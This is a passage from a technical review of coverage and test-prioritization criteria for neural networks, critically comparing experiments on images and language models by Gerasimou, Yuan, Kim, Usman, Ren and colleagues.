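The diversity measures found almost no errors among small distortions. The backward loss, a directed measure, also performed poorly outside its scope, finding fewer errors than neuron coverage with natural transformations on CIFAR-100. When the search allowed both small distortions and natural transformations, using the mixed margin reduced accuracy to 0.00% in all eight combinations. Results were similar when Wang and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the network's own predictions for the original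 images.

The experiment is convincing about small distortions, but the table exaggerates the backward loss's advantage. The backward loss was used to calculate the best distortion, while the other measures could only be used to select from 140 random ones. On CIFAR-100, the backward loss beat neuron coverage by 66 percentage points, but the forward margin, which was also limited to random distortions, beat it by about 8.

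For natural transformations, the design partly guarantees the result. The forward margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so selecting by it always yields a misclassified version if there is one. In the first round, no other way of choosing from the same versions could find more errors.

The experiment also used diversity measures to rank versions of a single image, although diversity is a property of a set. It measured the number of errors but not whether they were of different kinds. It therefore shows that diversity is a poor guide to which alteration will fool a network, but not that a diverse test set is less useful. The experiment also left out neural coverage (NLC), even though a generator guided by NLC had found more errors than random alteration did.

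Wang and colleagues point out that tests drawn from only one group of people can hide poor performance on another group, so they don't claim that diversity is useless. This exception would be hard to confine to fairness, because a test set with no camels in pastures hides an error in the same way.

### Ranking inputs without labels

Testers who are choosing which photographs to label can't calculate the forward margin, because it depends on the correct answer. The usual substitute is the network's uncertainty. DeepGini, a common measure from 2020, scores an input as

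1 − Σ_c p_c²

where p_c is the probability that the network gives class c. The score is 0.5 when the network is evenly split between two classes and close to 0 when it is nearly certain of one. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) confirmed that DeepGini is very good at ranking misclassified inputs first, and found that even simpler uncertainty scores did about as well.

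Testers can't use uncertainty to find errors that the network makes with confidence. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of an altered picture of an ostrich that a network calls a panda with 99% confidence. The picture's DeepGini score would be about 0.02, so DeepGini would rank it near the bottom. If testers had the correct label, they could rank by forward margin instead, which would put the picture near the top.

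The same happens in the altered cow-and-camel network. A camel in a lush pasture at (0.4, 1.0) and a cow in the desert at (0.9, 0) both give y = 1.8. The network classifies both as cows with equal confidence, so any score based on its output is the same for the error and the correct answer.

Researchers have tried to improve on uncertainty scores. To find more high-confidence errors, *FAST* (2024) adjusts the scores by selecting among the network's internal features. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) combines uncertainty with a measure of how unusual an input is compared with the training data. Measuring unusualness is also the idea behind surprise coverage, but this paper uses it to rank inputs.

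### Many errors with one cause

A ranked list can also be repetitive. In the altered network, every camel with s = 0.2 and b above 0.6 has a positive margin, so a tester could fill a list with hundreds of camels in pastures. These errors would all come from one fault, meaning a common cause of a group of wrong predictions. For this reason, Aghababaeyan and colleagues call comparisons based on the number of wrong predictions highly misleading. They estimate the number of faults by grouping similar errors into clusters.

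Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, counted both errors and clusters for 15 selection methods. In one test, the methods selected between 500 and 1,000 film reviews for a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Choosing the reviews with the highest distance-based surprise found 610 errors on average, in 2.67 clusters. Random selection found only 109 errors, but in 2.83 clusters, and DeepGini found 356 in 2.33.

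Zhang and colleagues tested whether clusters correspond to faults by retraining networks on most of one cluster. For film reviews, this raised accuracy on the rest of that cluster by 79 percentage points on average, compared with 16 points on other clusters.

Repetition isn't always a problem, though. When LeNet-5 was tested on digits, selecting for surprise found about 60 errors in 12 clusters, while random selection found one error and no clusters. LeNet-5 gets fewer than 2% of those digits wrong, so a small random sample contains hardly any errors. Ranking probably helps find varied errors when errors are rare, but the risk of repetition grows when many errors share a few causes.

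Other results are also mixed. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) defines an error type as a pair of labels, the correct one and the wrong one. Of the methods it compared, only its own consistently found more error types than random selection. But in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026), DeepGini found 360 distinct failures on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 5% of the test images, close to the 374 found by the paper's own method.

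### When to stop and what to report

A coverage criterion with a known maximum gives the tester a target, but a ranked list has no stopping point before its end. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose an economic stopping rule in *AdaStop*. If labelling an image costs c and finding an error is worth v, the tester should stop when the chance that the next label reveals an error falls below c/v. With a cost of $1 and a value of $20, this threshold is 5%. The rule estimates the chance of an error from the last 20 labels.

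On CIFAR-10, with a network that misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 images, the rule stopped after 23.5% of the images and found 945 of the errors. That is efficient, but it missed 251 errors. The rule also responds less to the value of an error than the formula suggests. An estimate from 20 labels can only be a multiple of 5%, so any threshold up to 5% means stopping after 20 labels in a row without an error. Shen and colleagues found the same stopping point for thresholds from 1% to 5%, so a tester who valued each error at $100 would have stopped at the same place as one who valued it at $20.

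A stopping rule also doesn't establish what the tests covered. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a safety case as a justification that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment. A list of errors doesn't show which parts of that environment the tester examined. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that people can overestimate safety if they ignore test data quality or out-of-scope use.

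An error-seeking test set also doesn't show how often the network fails. When Zhang and colleagues used selected inputs to estimate classifiers' accuracy, the estimates were off by an average of 73 percentage points with surprise and 36 with DeepGini. The average error was about 2 points with random selection or geometric diversity. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, found a better compromise for models that classify program code. They grouped inputs by estimated risk, sampled from every group and weighted the results by group size. This method generally estimated accuracy slightly better than random sampling.

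### Adding diversity back

A tester can also look for errors and diversity together. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) searches for test sets that have both a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity. Across five networks and four image data sets, it was consistently the best at detecting faults, beating the next-best method by up to 4 percentage points. A different hybrid selects uncertain inputs from those that resemble the training data and random inputs from the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' test on film reviews, it found by far the most clusters, 16.67 on average.

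These results suggest that variety is more useful among inputs that the network is likely to get wrong. But DeepGD scores uncertainty and diversity separately, so the features that make its images diverse may not be the ones that make the network uncertain.

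## Do criteria tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones?

To test whether a coverage criterion distinguishes relevant changes from irrelevant ones, an experimenter can make a relevant change in one test set and an equally large irrelevant change in another, then compare the scores. Gerasimou and colleagues came close to this design in 2020, when they tested whether importance-driven coverage responds more to changes in the parts of an image that a network relies on. Other researchers have varied the number of distinct images or classes in a test set.

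### Noise on relevant pixels and on random pixels

Gerasimou and colleagues used relevance propagation to find the 2% of pixels in each image of an ordinary test set that contributed most to the network's output. That meant 15 pixels for a handwritten digit, 20 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 200 for a frame from a car's camera. They then made two copies of each image, one with random noise on those pixels and one with the same kind of noise on equally many randomly chosen pixels. The first copies form the relevant-pixel set, which they call "semantically diverse", and the second form the random-pixel set, which they call "numerically diverse". They added each set separately to the original test set, computed coverage for both combinations and averaged the results over five runs.

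A strength of the design is that both combinations contain the same number of images, made from the same originals, and differ only in where the noise is. The table shows importance-driven coverage in percent for six important neurons (m = 6), with the standard deviation over the five runs in parentheses.

| Network | Original test set | With random-pixel set | With relevant-pixel set |
|---|---|---|---|
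| LeNet-1 | 34.6 (2.2) | 38.0 (2.5) | 38.8 (2.4) |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8 (2.7) | 64.2 (2.7) | 65.8 (2.7) |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0 (3.0) | 51.1 (2.9) | 52.1 (2.8) |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 29.4 (1.3) | 37.9 (1.5) | 39.0 (1.4) |
| Dave-2 | 19.1 (0.7) | 26.0 (1.1) | 28.5 (1.1) |

The relevant-pixel set scored higher on all five networks, and also with 8, 10 and 12 important neurons. But across the five networks, noise on random pixels raised the scores 73% to 89% as much as noise on relevant pixels did, so the criterion separates the two only weakly. On LeNet-4, random-pixel noise added 5.4 percentage points and relevant-pixel noise added 7.0. There are at most 486 combinations to cover, so this gap of 1.6 points is at most about eight combinations after 10,000 images were added.

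With six important neurons (m = 6), the gap is smaller than the standard deviations on every network except Dave-2. The separation improves as m rises, and at m = 12 the gap exceeds both standard deviations on all five networks, but the scores are then very low (6.9% against 6.3% on LeNet-4).

The standard deviations may also overstate the uncertainty. Even the score for the original test set, which contains no noise, varies by 2.7 points between runs on LeNet-4. The cause of that variation probably moved all three scores up or down together, in which case the gap varies less than the individual scores. The gap for each run would show whether this is true, but the paper gives only averages.

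The effect is probably real but small, and the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence for it than the size of any one gap. All 20 comparisons favour the relevant-pixel set, but they should count as only five because the four values of m share the same networks and much the same images. If the location of the noise made no difference, all five would favour that set about 3% of the time.

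### How the other criteria scored the same images

Gerasimou and colleagues ran the same comparison with seven other criteria. Each cell shows two scores in percent, first with the random-pixel set and then with the relevant-pixel set.

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 classifier | Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 20.7 / 20.5 | 44.1 / 43.4 | 51.7 / 50.6 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 66.7 / 64.7 |
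| k-multisection neuron coverage | 51.3 / 48.2 | 54.4 / 50.8 | 52.0 / 48.4 | 43.5 / 41.5 | 50.9 / 46.6 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 22.5 / 21.5 | 12.3 / 11.7 | 12.1 / 11.5 | 9.5 / 9.5 | 24.7 / 21.4 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 14.6 / 13.8 | 15.0 / 14.3 | 18.1 / 17.3 | 8.9 / 8.9 | 46.9 / 41.0 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 100 / 100 | 91.7 / 91.6 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 17.0 / 16.6 | 52.1 / 50.0 |
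| Distance-based surprise coverage | 91.7 / 92.3 | 66.8 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 61.4 | over 3 hours | not applicable |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3.3 / 3.2 | 16.7 / 16.5 | 16.5 / 16.8 | over 3 hours | 4.6 / 4.7 |

The five structural criteria scored the random-pixel set higher than the relevant-pixel set in 22 of 25 comparisons and tied in the other three. This result is more striking than the small advantage for importance-driven coverage, because a tester who used k-multisection coverage to choose between the two sets would have picked the wrong one every time.

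Surprise coverage does not fit this pattern. It scored the relevant-pixel set higher in four of seven comparisons, mostly by a few tenths of a point, so it seems not to distinguish the two sets. According to the paper's summary, the rival criteria scored the relevant-pixel set lower except on LeNet-1, but both forms of surprise coverage scored it higher on LeNet-5, as did the likelihood-based form on Dave-2.

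The surprise figures also need some caution. In a companion experiment on LeNet-4, likelihood-based surprise coverage fell from 14.4% to 10.9% when Gerasimou and colleagues added noisy images to the original test set. This coverage counts the levels reached, so adding tests cannot lower it. Either the settings changed between the two measurements or there is an error. Neuron coverage for the unaltered test set on LeNet-4 also differs between experiments. It is 37.9% in the pixel experiment and 63.7% in the companion experiment, while importance-driven coverage is 58.8% in both.

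The location of the random pixels may explain why noise on them scores higher on structural criteria. The edges of a digit image are nearly always black, and relevant pixels are likely to sit on or near the strokes. Random noise often falls on the edges, where the network saw almost nothing but zeros in training, so it can produce activations that no training image did. If this explanation is right, the noise scored higher because it was unlike the training images rather than because it changed irrelevant pixels.

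### Different layers, different neurons

Gerasimou and colleagues did not compute all the criteria on the same part of the network, which further weakens the comparison between importance-driven coverage and its rivals. They computed importance-driven coverage on the last hidden layer only, and used the settings recommended in the original papers for the rivals.

The released DeepImportance code measures importance-driven coverage on one chosen layer, but measures k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage on every layer except those the user excludes. Early layers respond to small local patterns, so noise anywhere in the image can affect them, whereas later layers may filter much of it out. Some of the advantage of importance-driven coverage could therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the choice of neurons.

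A simple control would have separated these explanations. The criterion uses six of the 120 neurons in LeNet-4's last hidden layer. Repeating the calculation with six randomly chosen neurons from that layer would show how much the result depends on the choice of neurons. Gerasimou and colleagues used random neurons as a control when they measured how far activations moved, but not in this experiment. They also scored the relevant-pixel set in several different layers, but not the random-pixel set, so those results don't show whether the criterion separates the two sets better in some layers than others.

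(The released version of DeepImportance also appears to contain an indexing slip. It builds the clusters from one layer's activations on the training data, then compares them with the test activations of the layer before. The published scores may come from a version without this mismatch.)

### What "semantically diverse" means here

Relevance propagation determined both which pixels to disturb and which neurons to count, as it did in the measurement of activation distances. A pixel usually receives high relevance because it feeds neurons with high relevance. Noise on that pixel tends to change those neurons' activations, so a criterion that counts only those neurons has a built-in advantage on these images. Choosing the pixels by an unrelated method would remove this advantage. For example, a tester could cover parts of the image one at a time and see which ones change the network's answer,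 or ask people to outline the object.

The bigger limitation concerns the word "semantically", because the noise in both sets is irrelevant to the task. A digit with noise on 15 pixels is still the same digit, and a road with noise on 200 pixels still calls for the same steering angle. The relevant-pixel set differs in having noise on the pixels that most influence the model's output, so the experiment tests for relevance to the model. It can't show whether importance-driven coverage favours changes that alter the correct answer, because neither set contains any.

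The cow-and-camel network that relies on the background, with y = 2·n1 + n2, shows the difference. For a camel in a pasture, with shape s = 0.1 and background b = 0.9, the output is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the network classifies the camel as a cow. Relevance propagation attributes 0.9 of the score to the background and 0.2 to the animal. Noise on the background would therefore belong in the relevant-pixel set, but noise on the animal would not. The same applies to neurons in DeepImportance, because its code starts from the class the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is correct.

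Gerasimou and colleagues note that the networks were always less confident on the relevant-pixel set, and they take this as support for their conclusion. The lower confidence confirms that the noise hit pixels the networks use. But it also means that the two sets were matched only in the number of pixels changed, not in how much the changes disturbed the networks. Any measure that tracked the size of the disturbance near the output might have ranked the sets in the same order without identifying important neurons.

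The result still has some value for testers looking for spurious features. They want a criterion that responds to whatever features the model uses, and importance-driven coverage did this slightly better than the structural criteria. I would not draw a stronger conclusion from it, including in a safety case.

### Noisy copies of a hundred images

Yuan and colleagues studied this question using large but repetitive test sets. They repeatedly added faint noise to 100 random images from a standard test set, making one set of copies as large as the full test set and another ten times as large. For text, they shuffled the words of film reviews instead. They argued that the full test set is the most diverse, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one, and that a good criterion should rank them in that order.

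The table gives their results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, whose full test set has 10,000 images. Each score is the increase over what the training images had already covered.

| Criterion | Full test set | Same-size copies | Tenfold copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 (%) | 2.15 | 2.52 | 4.54 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage, 100 sections (%) | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (%) | 0 | 1.75 | 4.85 |
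| Strong neuron activation coverage (%) | 0 | 0.97 | 2.62 |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 10 (%) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Top-k neuron patterns, k = 10 (patterns) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cluster-based coverage (clusters) | 55 | 44 | 60 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage (levels) | 44 | 83 | 69 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage (levels) | 146 | 307 | 426 |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

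NLC produced the expected order in all six combinations of three networks and two data sets. Cluster-based coverage produced it in 4 of 18 settings, all on ImageNet, and no other criterion produced it in any image test. Top-k neuron patterns did worst in a sense, because the criterion counted every noisy copy as a new pattern, so its score was just the number of images.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond to quantity rather than diversity. That explains why the tenfold set usually scored highest, but not the difference between the full test set and the same-size set of copies. K-multisection coverage rose three times as much for 10,000 copies of 100 images as for 10,000 different images. More likely, noise pushes neurons into sections that clean images rarely reach. Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about surprise coverage, which they say responds to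 dissimilarity from the training data.

The baseline adds to the effect. The 50,000 training images had already covered most of what ordinary photographs cover, so the full test set's score counted only the little it added. The full test set might have compared better with the copies if coverage had been measured from zero. A tester who wants to know how varied a test set is, rather than how much it adds to the training data, would need scores measured that way.

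Even so, the experiment shows that a high structural score is not a reliable sign of decision-relevant diversity. Under several criteria, the faint noise raised coverage more than thousands of new images of animals and vehicles did, even though the noise is irrelevant to the task.

### Whether the copies are less diverse

Kim and colleagues reject the ranking this experiment relies on, arguing that diversity depends on how it is measured. A tester could compare pixels, positions in the latent space of an autoencoder, or activations inside the network under test. Two images that look identical to a person can produce very different activations, as an adversarial example and its original do. Noisy copies that seem redundant to a person may therefore produce new activations in the network.

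To support this, they recorded histograms of neuron activations on CIFAR-10 and compared the histogram for each reduced set with that for the full test set. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two histograms are identical and grows as they differ. For histograms P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½·Σᵢ Pᵢ·log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½·Σᵢ Qᵢ·log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

where i runs over the bars of the histogram. They repeated the measurement on 20 separately trained networks.

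| Reduced set | Divergence from the full test set |
|---|---|
| 100 images, one from each of 100 clusters | 2.18 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Noisy copies of those 100 images | 7.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Set based on 100 randomly chosen images | 5.87 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Noisy copies of 100 images from a single cluster | 1.14 × 10⁻² |

The set based on randomly chosen images, the selection method Yuan and colleagues used, came almost 200 times closer to the full test set than the copies from a single cluster. Kim and colleagues conclude that noisy copies are not necessarily less diverse, and that their diversity depends on which images the tester copies.

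In these figures, 100 random images have a similar *average* effect on the network to 10,000. This is roughly as expected of any random sample, and it is a weak test of diversity. Leaving a few rare images out of a set hardly changes its average histogram, but those images may be the ones that reveal an error. For example, 100 photographs of animals and vehicles could closely match the overall distribution without including a camel in a pasture.

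Their other evidence is even weaker. They grouped the CIFAR-10 test images into 40 clusters in a latent space and found that 40 images, one from each cluster, represented the full set's diversity. But choosing one image from each cluster guarantees that every cluster is covered. They don't report how many clusters 100 random images would reach, which would be more relevant.

The two papers are partly about different kinds of diversity. If diversity means variety in the network's internal states, Kim and colleagues are right that nobody can simply assume the ranking, and a high k-multisection score for noisy copies may accurately reflect what happened inside the network. For a tester interested in task-relevant features, the full test set is surely more diverse than noisy copies of 100 of its images, because the copies add no new animals, poses or scenes. Where the tenfold set ranks is less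 clear on either view, since it contains no more originals than the same-size set.

### Changes that leave the prediction alone

Yuan and colleagues ran a further check on criteria that seemed to detect adversarial examples. They took 1,000 test images and applied adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's predictions. They expected the altered images to score above zero but below the full test set, because the full set was ten times larger and the changes left the predictions the same.

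NLC met this expectation in all six combinations of three networks and two attack methods. Distance-based surprise coverage met it in one. On ResNet50, the 1,000 altered images from one attack covered 463 new surprise levels, while all 10,000 ordinary images covered 146. The images from the other attack covered no new levels. Boundary and strong activation coverage failed in all six combinations because their scores were either zero or higher than the full test set's. Yuan and colleagues infer that these criteria had been responding to the adversarial changes themselves rather than to the errors that such changes usually cause.

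Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images may be good tests even though the network classifies them correctly. The changes push an image towards the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different network might misclassify it. They checked this with mutants, which are versions of a network with a deliberate mistake, such as a badly chosen training setting. A test set "kills" a mutant if it shows that the mutant behaves differently from the original. Of 101 mutants on CIFAR-10, the ordinary test set killed 44 and the altered one killed 46.

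A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the perturbed images are better tests, but it is evidence against the assumption that they are worse. However, this comparison differs slightly from the one Yuan and colleagues made. Kim and colleagues describe perturbing the original test set, not a sample of 1,000 images from it, which would remove the tenfold difference in size that was half the reason for expecting a lower score.

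The exchange shows that the relevance of a change depends largely on the purpose of the test. The adversarial changes are irrelevant to the task, but they move the network towards a different answer. A criterion that gives them credit is responding to something relevant to the model, which a tester may or may not want.

### More classes in the same number of images

Noise never changes the correct answer, so experiments with noise can only show whether irrelevant changes raise a criterion's score. Usman and colleagues varied the number of different digits, and therefore of correct answers, in a test set of fixed size. The set with all ten digits scored highest on most structural criteria.

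How much higher is harder to say. Their graph rescales each criterion's scores by the formula

(C_α − C₁) / (largest difference − smallest difference)

where C_α is the coverage of the set with α digits, C₁ is the coverage of the one-digit set, and the differences are those between each set and the one-digit set. A criterion that rises from 50% to 51% therefore looks the same as one that rises from 50% to 90%. The result establishes a direction but not a size.

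Yuan and colleagues partly filled this gap with an experiment on BigGAN, a network that generates an image of a requested class. They started with 32,000 requests spread evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then either reduced the number of requests per class or removed whole classes. The table lists some of the scores.

| Requests | Classes | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 (%) | Top-1 neuron coverage (%) | Cluster-based coverage (clusters) | NLC |
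|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10 | 86.66 | 31.69 | 347 | 1,051.63 |
| 16,000 | 10 | 84.88 | 27.75 | 302 | 776.29 |
| 16,000 | 5 | 82.85 | 27.16 | 232 | 280.67 |
| 3,200 | 10 | 79.70 | 16.95 | 175 | 653.62 |
| 3,200 | 1 | 76.90 | 15.56 | 89 | 178.92 |

Yuan and colleagues again conclude that the older criteria measure quantity and not diversity, because 16,000 requests for five classes outscored 3,200 requests for all ten. But when the number of requests was equal, at either 16,000 or 3,200, all four criteria gave the set with more classes a higher score. So the older criteria do respond to the number of classes, though for neuron coverage and top-1 coverage this effect is small compared with that of adding requests, while the number of classes matters more with NLC.

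This agrees with what Usman and colleagues found at a fixed size. It suggests that a structural score may be useful for comparing two test sets of equal size, but that between sets of different sizes the score mostly reflects which is larger.

A criterion can reward more classes without distinguishing relevant changes from irrelevant ones, because images of ten digits also differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of ink and the position of the strokes. Neither experiment compared the effect of adding classes with that of an equally large irrelevant difference, such as slant or line thickness.

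In a separate test of a spurious feature, Usman and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which 600 of the 60,000 images had a small white square in the corner. The network learned to answer "7" whenever the square appeared. They then took 1,000 ordinary test images and replaced up to 10% of them with images containing the square. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rose, as did one version of top-k coverage. Neuron coverage and the sign-based criteria barely changed, and a few versions fell.

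Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75 responded to new digits but not to a feature that completely determined the network's output. A criterion's response to task-relevant variety is therefore a poor predictor of its response to a spurious feature.

### What a fair test would control

The cow-and-camel example suggests a design that would combine the strengths of these experiments. Suppose a starting set contains 100 photographs of camels in deserts. The experimenter tries three additions, each of 100 photographs, and records how far each raises the score:

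- more camels in deserts, to measure the effect of quantity alone
- camels in pastures, which vary the background
- cows in deserts, which vary the animal

A criterion that measures task-relevant diversity should rise most for the cows on any network. For a criterion that measures model-relevant diversity, the result should depend on the network, so the experimenter would train two, one on photographs that mix animals and backgrounds freely and another on photographs in which cows nearly always stand in pastures. If the second network has learned to rely on the background, the pasture photographs should raise the score much more on it than on the first. A criterion whose score rises equally for pastures and cows on both networks measures only variety.

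Changing a background usually alters far more pixels than changing an animal, so the experimenter would also have to match the size of the changes. Matching pixels alone is not enough, as the relevant-pixel experiment showed. It would be better to make each kind of change at several strengths and compare scores at equal pixel differences, then at equal activation differences. Artificial images, such as the dSprites images that Dola and colleagues used, make this easier because designers can set each feature separately.

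At least one version of the comparison should use the same layers for all criteria. Importance-driven coverage would need the control with randomly chosen neurons, and the method that selects neurons should not be used to select the changes. Reporting the gap between sets for each run, on several separately trained networks, would show whether a difference of one or two points is meaningful.

Kim and colleagues recommend using nested test sets, in which each set contains all of the previous one and some additional tests. This avoids arguments about which set is more diverse, because the larger set is always at least as strong, and the experimenter can measure how sensitive each criterion is to the additions. They also recommend checking criteria against a wide range of faults, ideally real ones that developers have encountered. No comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet, so they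 suggest mutants as a substitute.

Adding photographs to a test set always makes it larger, so comparing the set before and after one addition can't separate relevance from quantity. Comparing the three alternative additions to the camel photographs can, because all three are the same size. Nested sets suit only criteria whose scores can't fall when inputs are added. NLC's score can fall, so the experimenter would have to replace photographs instead of adding them, keeping the total fixed, as Usman and colleagues did with their digits.

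## Does the answer hold for language models?

The experiments described so far mostly used image classifiers. In October 2026, Ren and colleagues published a broad study of language models that uses one of the controls needed for a fair test. They added two equally large sets of altered texts to the same starting set. The alterations changed the model's answer in one of the added sets but not in the other.

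### What counts as a neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The models in this study are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which updates each token's list using information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each list separately.

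Ren and colleagues count outputs from both the attention module and the feed-forward network as neurons. An attention module has several "heads" working in parallel, and the researchers count the heads' outputs both before and after a final step combines them. In the feed-forward network, they count the outputs of the intermediate and final layers. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which are the numbers the attention module uses to compute what information each token receives from the others.

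A neuron in a transformer has a separate activation for every token. To get one number per text, Ren and colleagues take the average:

a(n, x) = (1/m) · Σ_t a(n, x, t)

Here m is the number of tokens in text x, and a(n, x, t) is the activation of neuron n on token t. Averaging takes little computation and makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a brief response. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "not" and 0 on the other 39 tokens of a film review. Its average is 0.25, so it counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.75, even though "not" may reverse the reviewer's verdict.

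The study covers six models released between 2018 and 2023, the largest with 7 billion parameters. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoder-only models, which turn a text into a representation that another layer can classify. GPT-2 and Llama are decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. T5 combines an encoder and a decoder. The study uses four classification tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting equivalent questions and identifying the logical relation between two sentences. It also uses two generation tasks, translation and summarization.

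Ren and colleagues tested neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, two versions of neural coverage (NLC) and causality-aware coverage. They excluded importance-driven coverage and neuron path coverage because both need relevance propagation, which they consider often impractical and unsuited to models that generate text. Causality-aware coverage is therefore the only criterion they tested that was designed around what drives a decision.

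### Alterations that change the answer and alterations that don't

The starting set for classification contained 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. The noise set contained altered versions of these texts that left the model's prediction unchanged. The error set contained versions for which an adversarial attack had changed the prediction. In one example from the question task, misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't affect the prediction, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes it.

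Adding the error set raised most scores. On Llama-2, boundary coverage rose from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%, depending on which of three attacks produced the errors. Many earlier researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the criterion detects errors. Ren and colleagues then replaced the error set with the noise set. The table shows how many percentage points each set added, first for noise and then for errors.

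| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

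On average, the errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than harmless noise did. The paper also gives this figure as 0.28, and the value calculated from its published table is about 0.23. In that table, the noise raised coverage about 95% as much as the errors did.

The average hides some differences between criteria. On the decoder-only models, neuron coverage rose twice as much for errors as for noise. Causality-aware coverage separated the two sets even better in relative terms, but its scores are so low (1.7% for the starting set on Llama-2) that it hardly affects an average of percentage points. Both scores rose more for errors than for noise by a statistically significant margin on all three types of model, while NLC did so on none of them. The original version of NLC fell when either set was added, which can happen because the score is based on variance.

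Both kinds of alteration are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, so the experiment tests relevance to the model's decision rather than to the task. It shows that most of these criteria respond to new elements in a text, almost regardless of whether those elements change the model's decision. Boundary coverage rises by about 20 points with either set, probably because misspellings are rare in the training texts.

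The two sets may not match perfectly. Ren and colleagues describe the alterations as similar but don't say how many words each set changed. If the attacks changed more words, even the small extra gain from errors could come from the amount of change. On the other hand, some of the noise may have changed the model's output a lot without flipping its answer, which would make the two sets harder to tell apart.

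### Varied texts, repeated texts and classes

The criteria were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues took a small sample of the 5,000 texts and altered it repeatedly to make a set of 5,000 near-copies and another set several times larger. Like Yuan and colleagues with images, they expected the original texts to score highest, then the larger set of copies, then the smaller. On the classification tasks, the scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting. On Llama-2, for example, boundary coverage was 45.0%, 36.2% and 26.3%. On the generation tasks, the order held in 18 of 22.

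This is nearly the reverse of the image results, in which NLC always produced the expected order and the older criteria almost never did. A likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues counted only what each set added to the coverage of the training images, whereas Ren and colleagues scored each set from a baseline of zero.

NLC had the worst record on the classification tasks, with three of six combinations in the expected order, but this count understates how well it did. The original version scored the full set at least 1.5 times as high as either set of copies on all three models in the comparison. It misordered only the two sets of copies, whose order was already debatable in the image experiment.

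A third experiment compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. On Llama-2, adding 2,500 texts from the same class raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while adding 2,500 from another class raised it to 45.0%.

As in the image experiments on classes, there was no comparison with an equally large irrelevant difference, such as one in length or style.

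### Coverage as a guide to making new texts

Ren and colleagues tested coverage as a guide for generating test inputs. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions of the procedure kept any variant that raised coverage and altered it further. The table shows how many variants changed the model's answer on the classification tasks.

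| Guide | Variants that changed the answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, which is 29% more errors. Coverage seems more useful here than in the noise experiment. Ren and colleagues suggest that a weak signal builds up over many rounds, as the search keeps discarding variants that produce nothing new.

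A simpler explanation, though, is that the guided versions could alter the same text repeatedly, while the random version altered only the original texts. A text with five changes is more likely to get a different answer than a text with one, regardless of why the search kept it. This would also explain why neuron coverage gained almost nothing and the combination gained most. Neuron coverage soon gets close to its maximum, so the search keeps few variants, while under the combination it keeps a variant if any of the three scores rises. A search that kept the same number of variants at random would show whether the coverage scores themselves help.

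### How far the results carry over to current models

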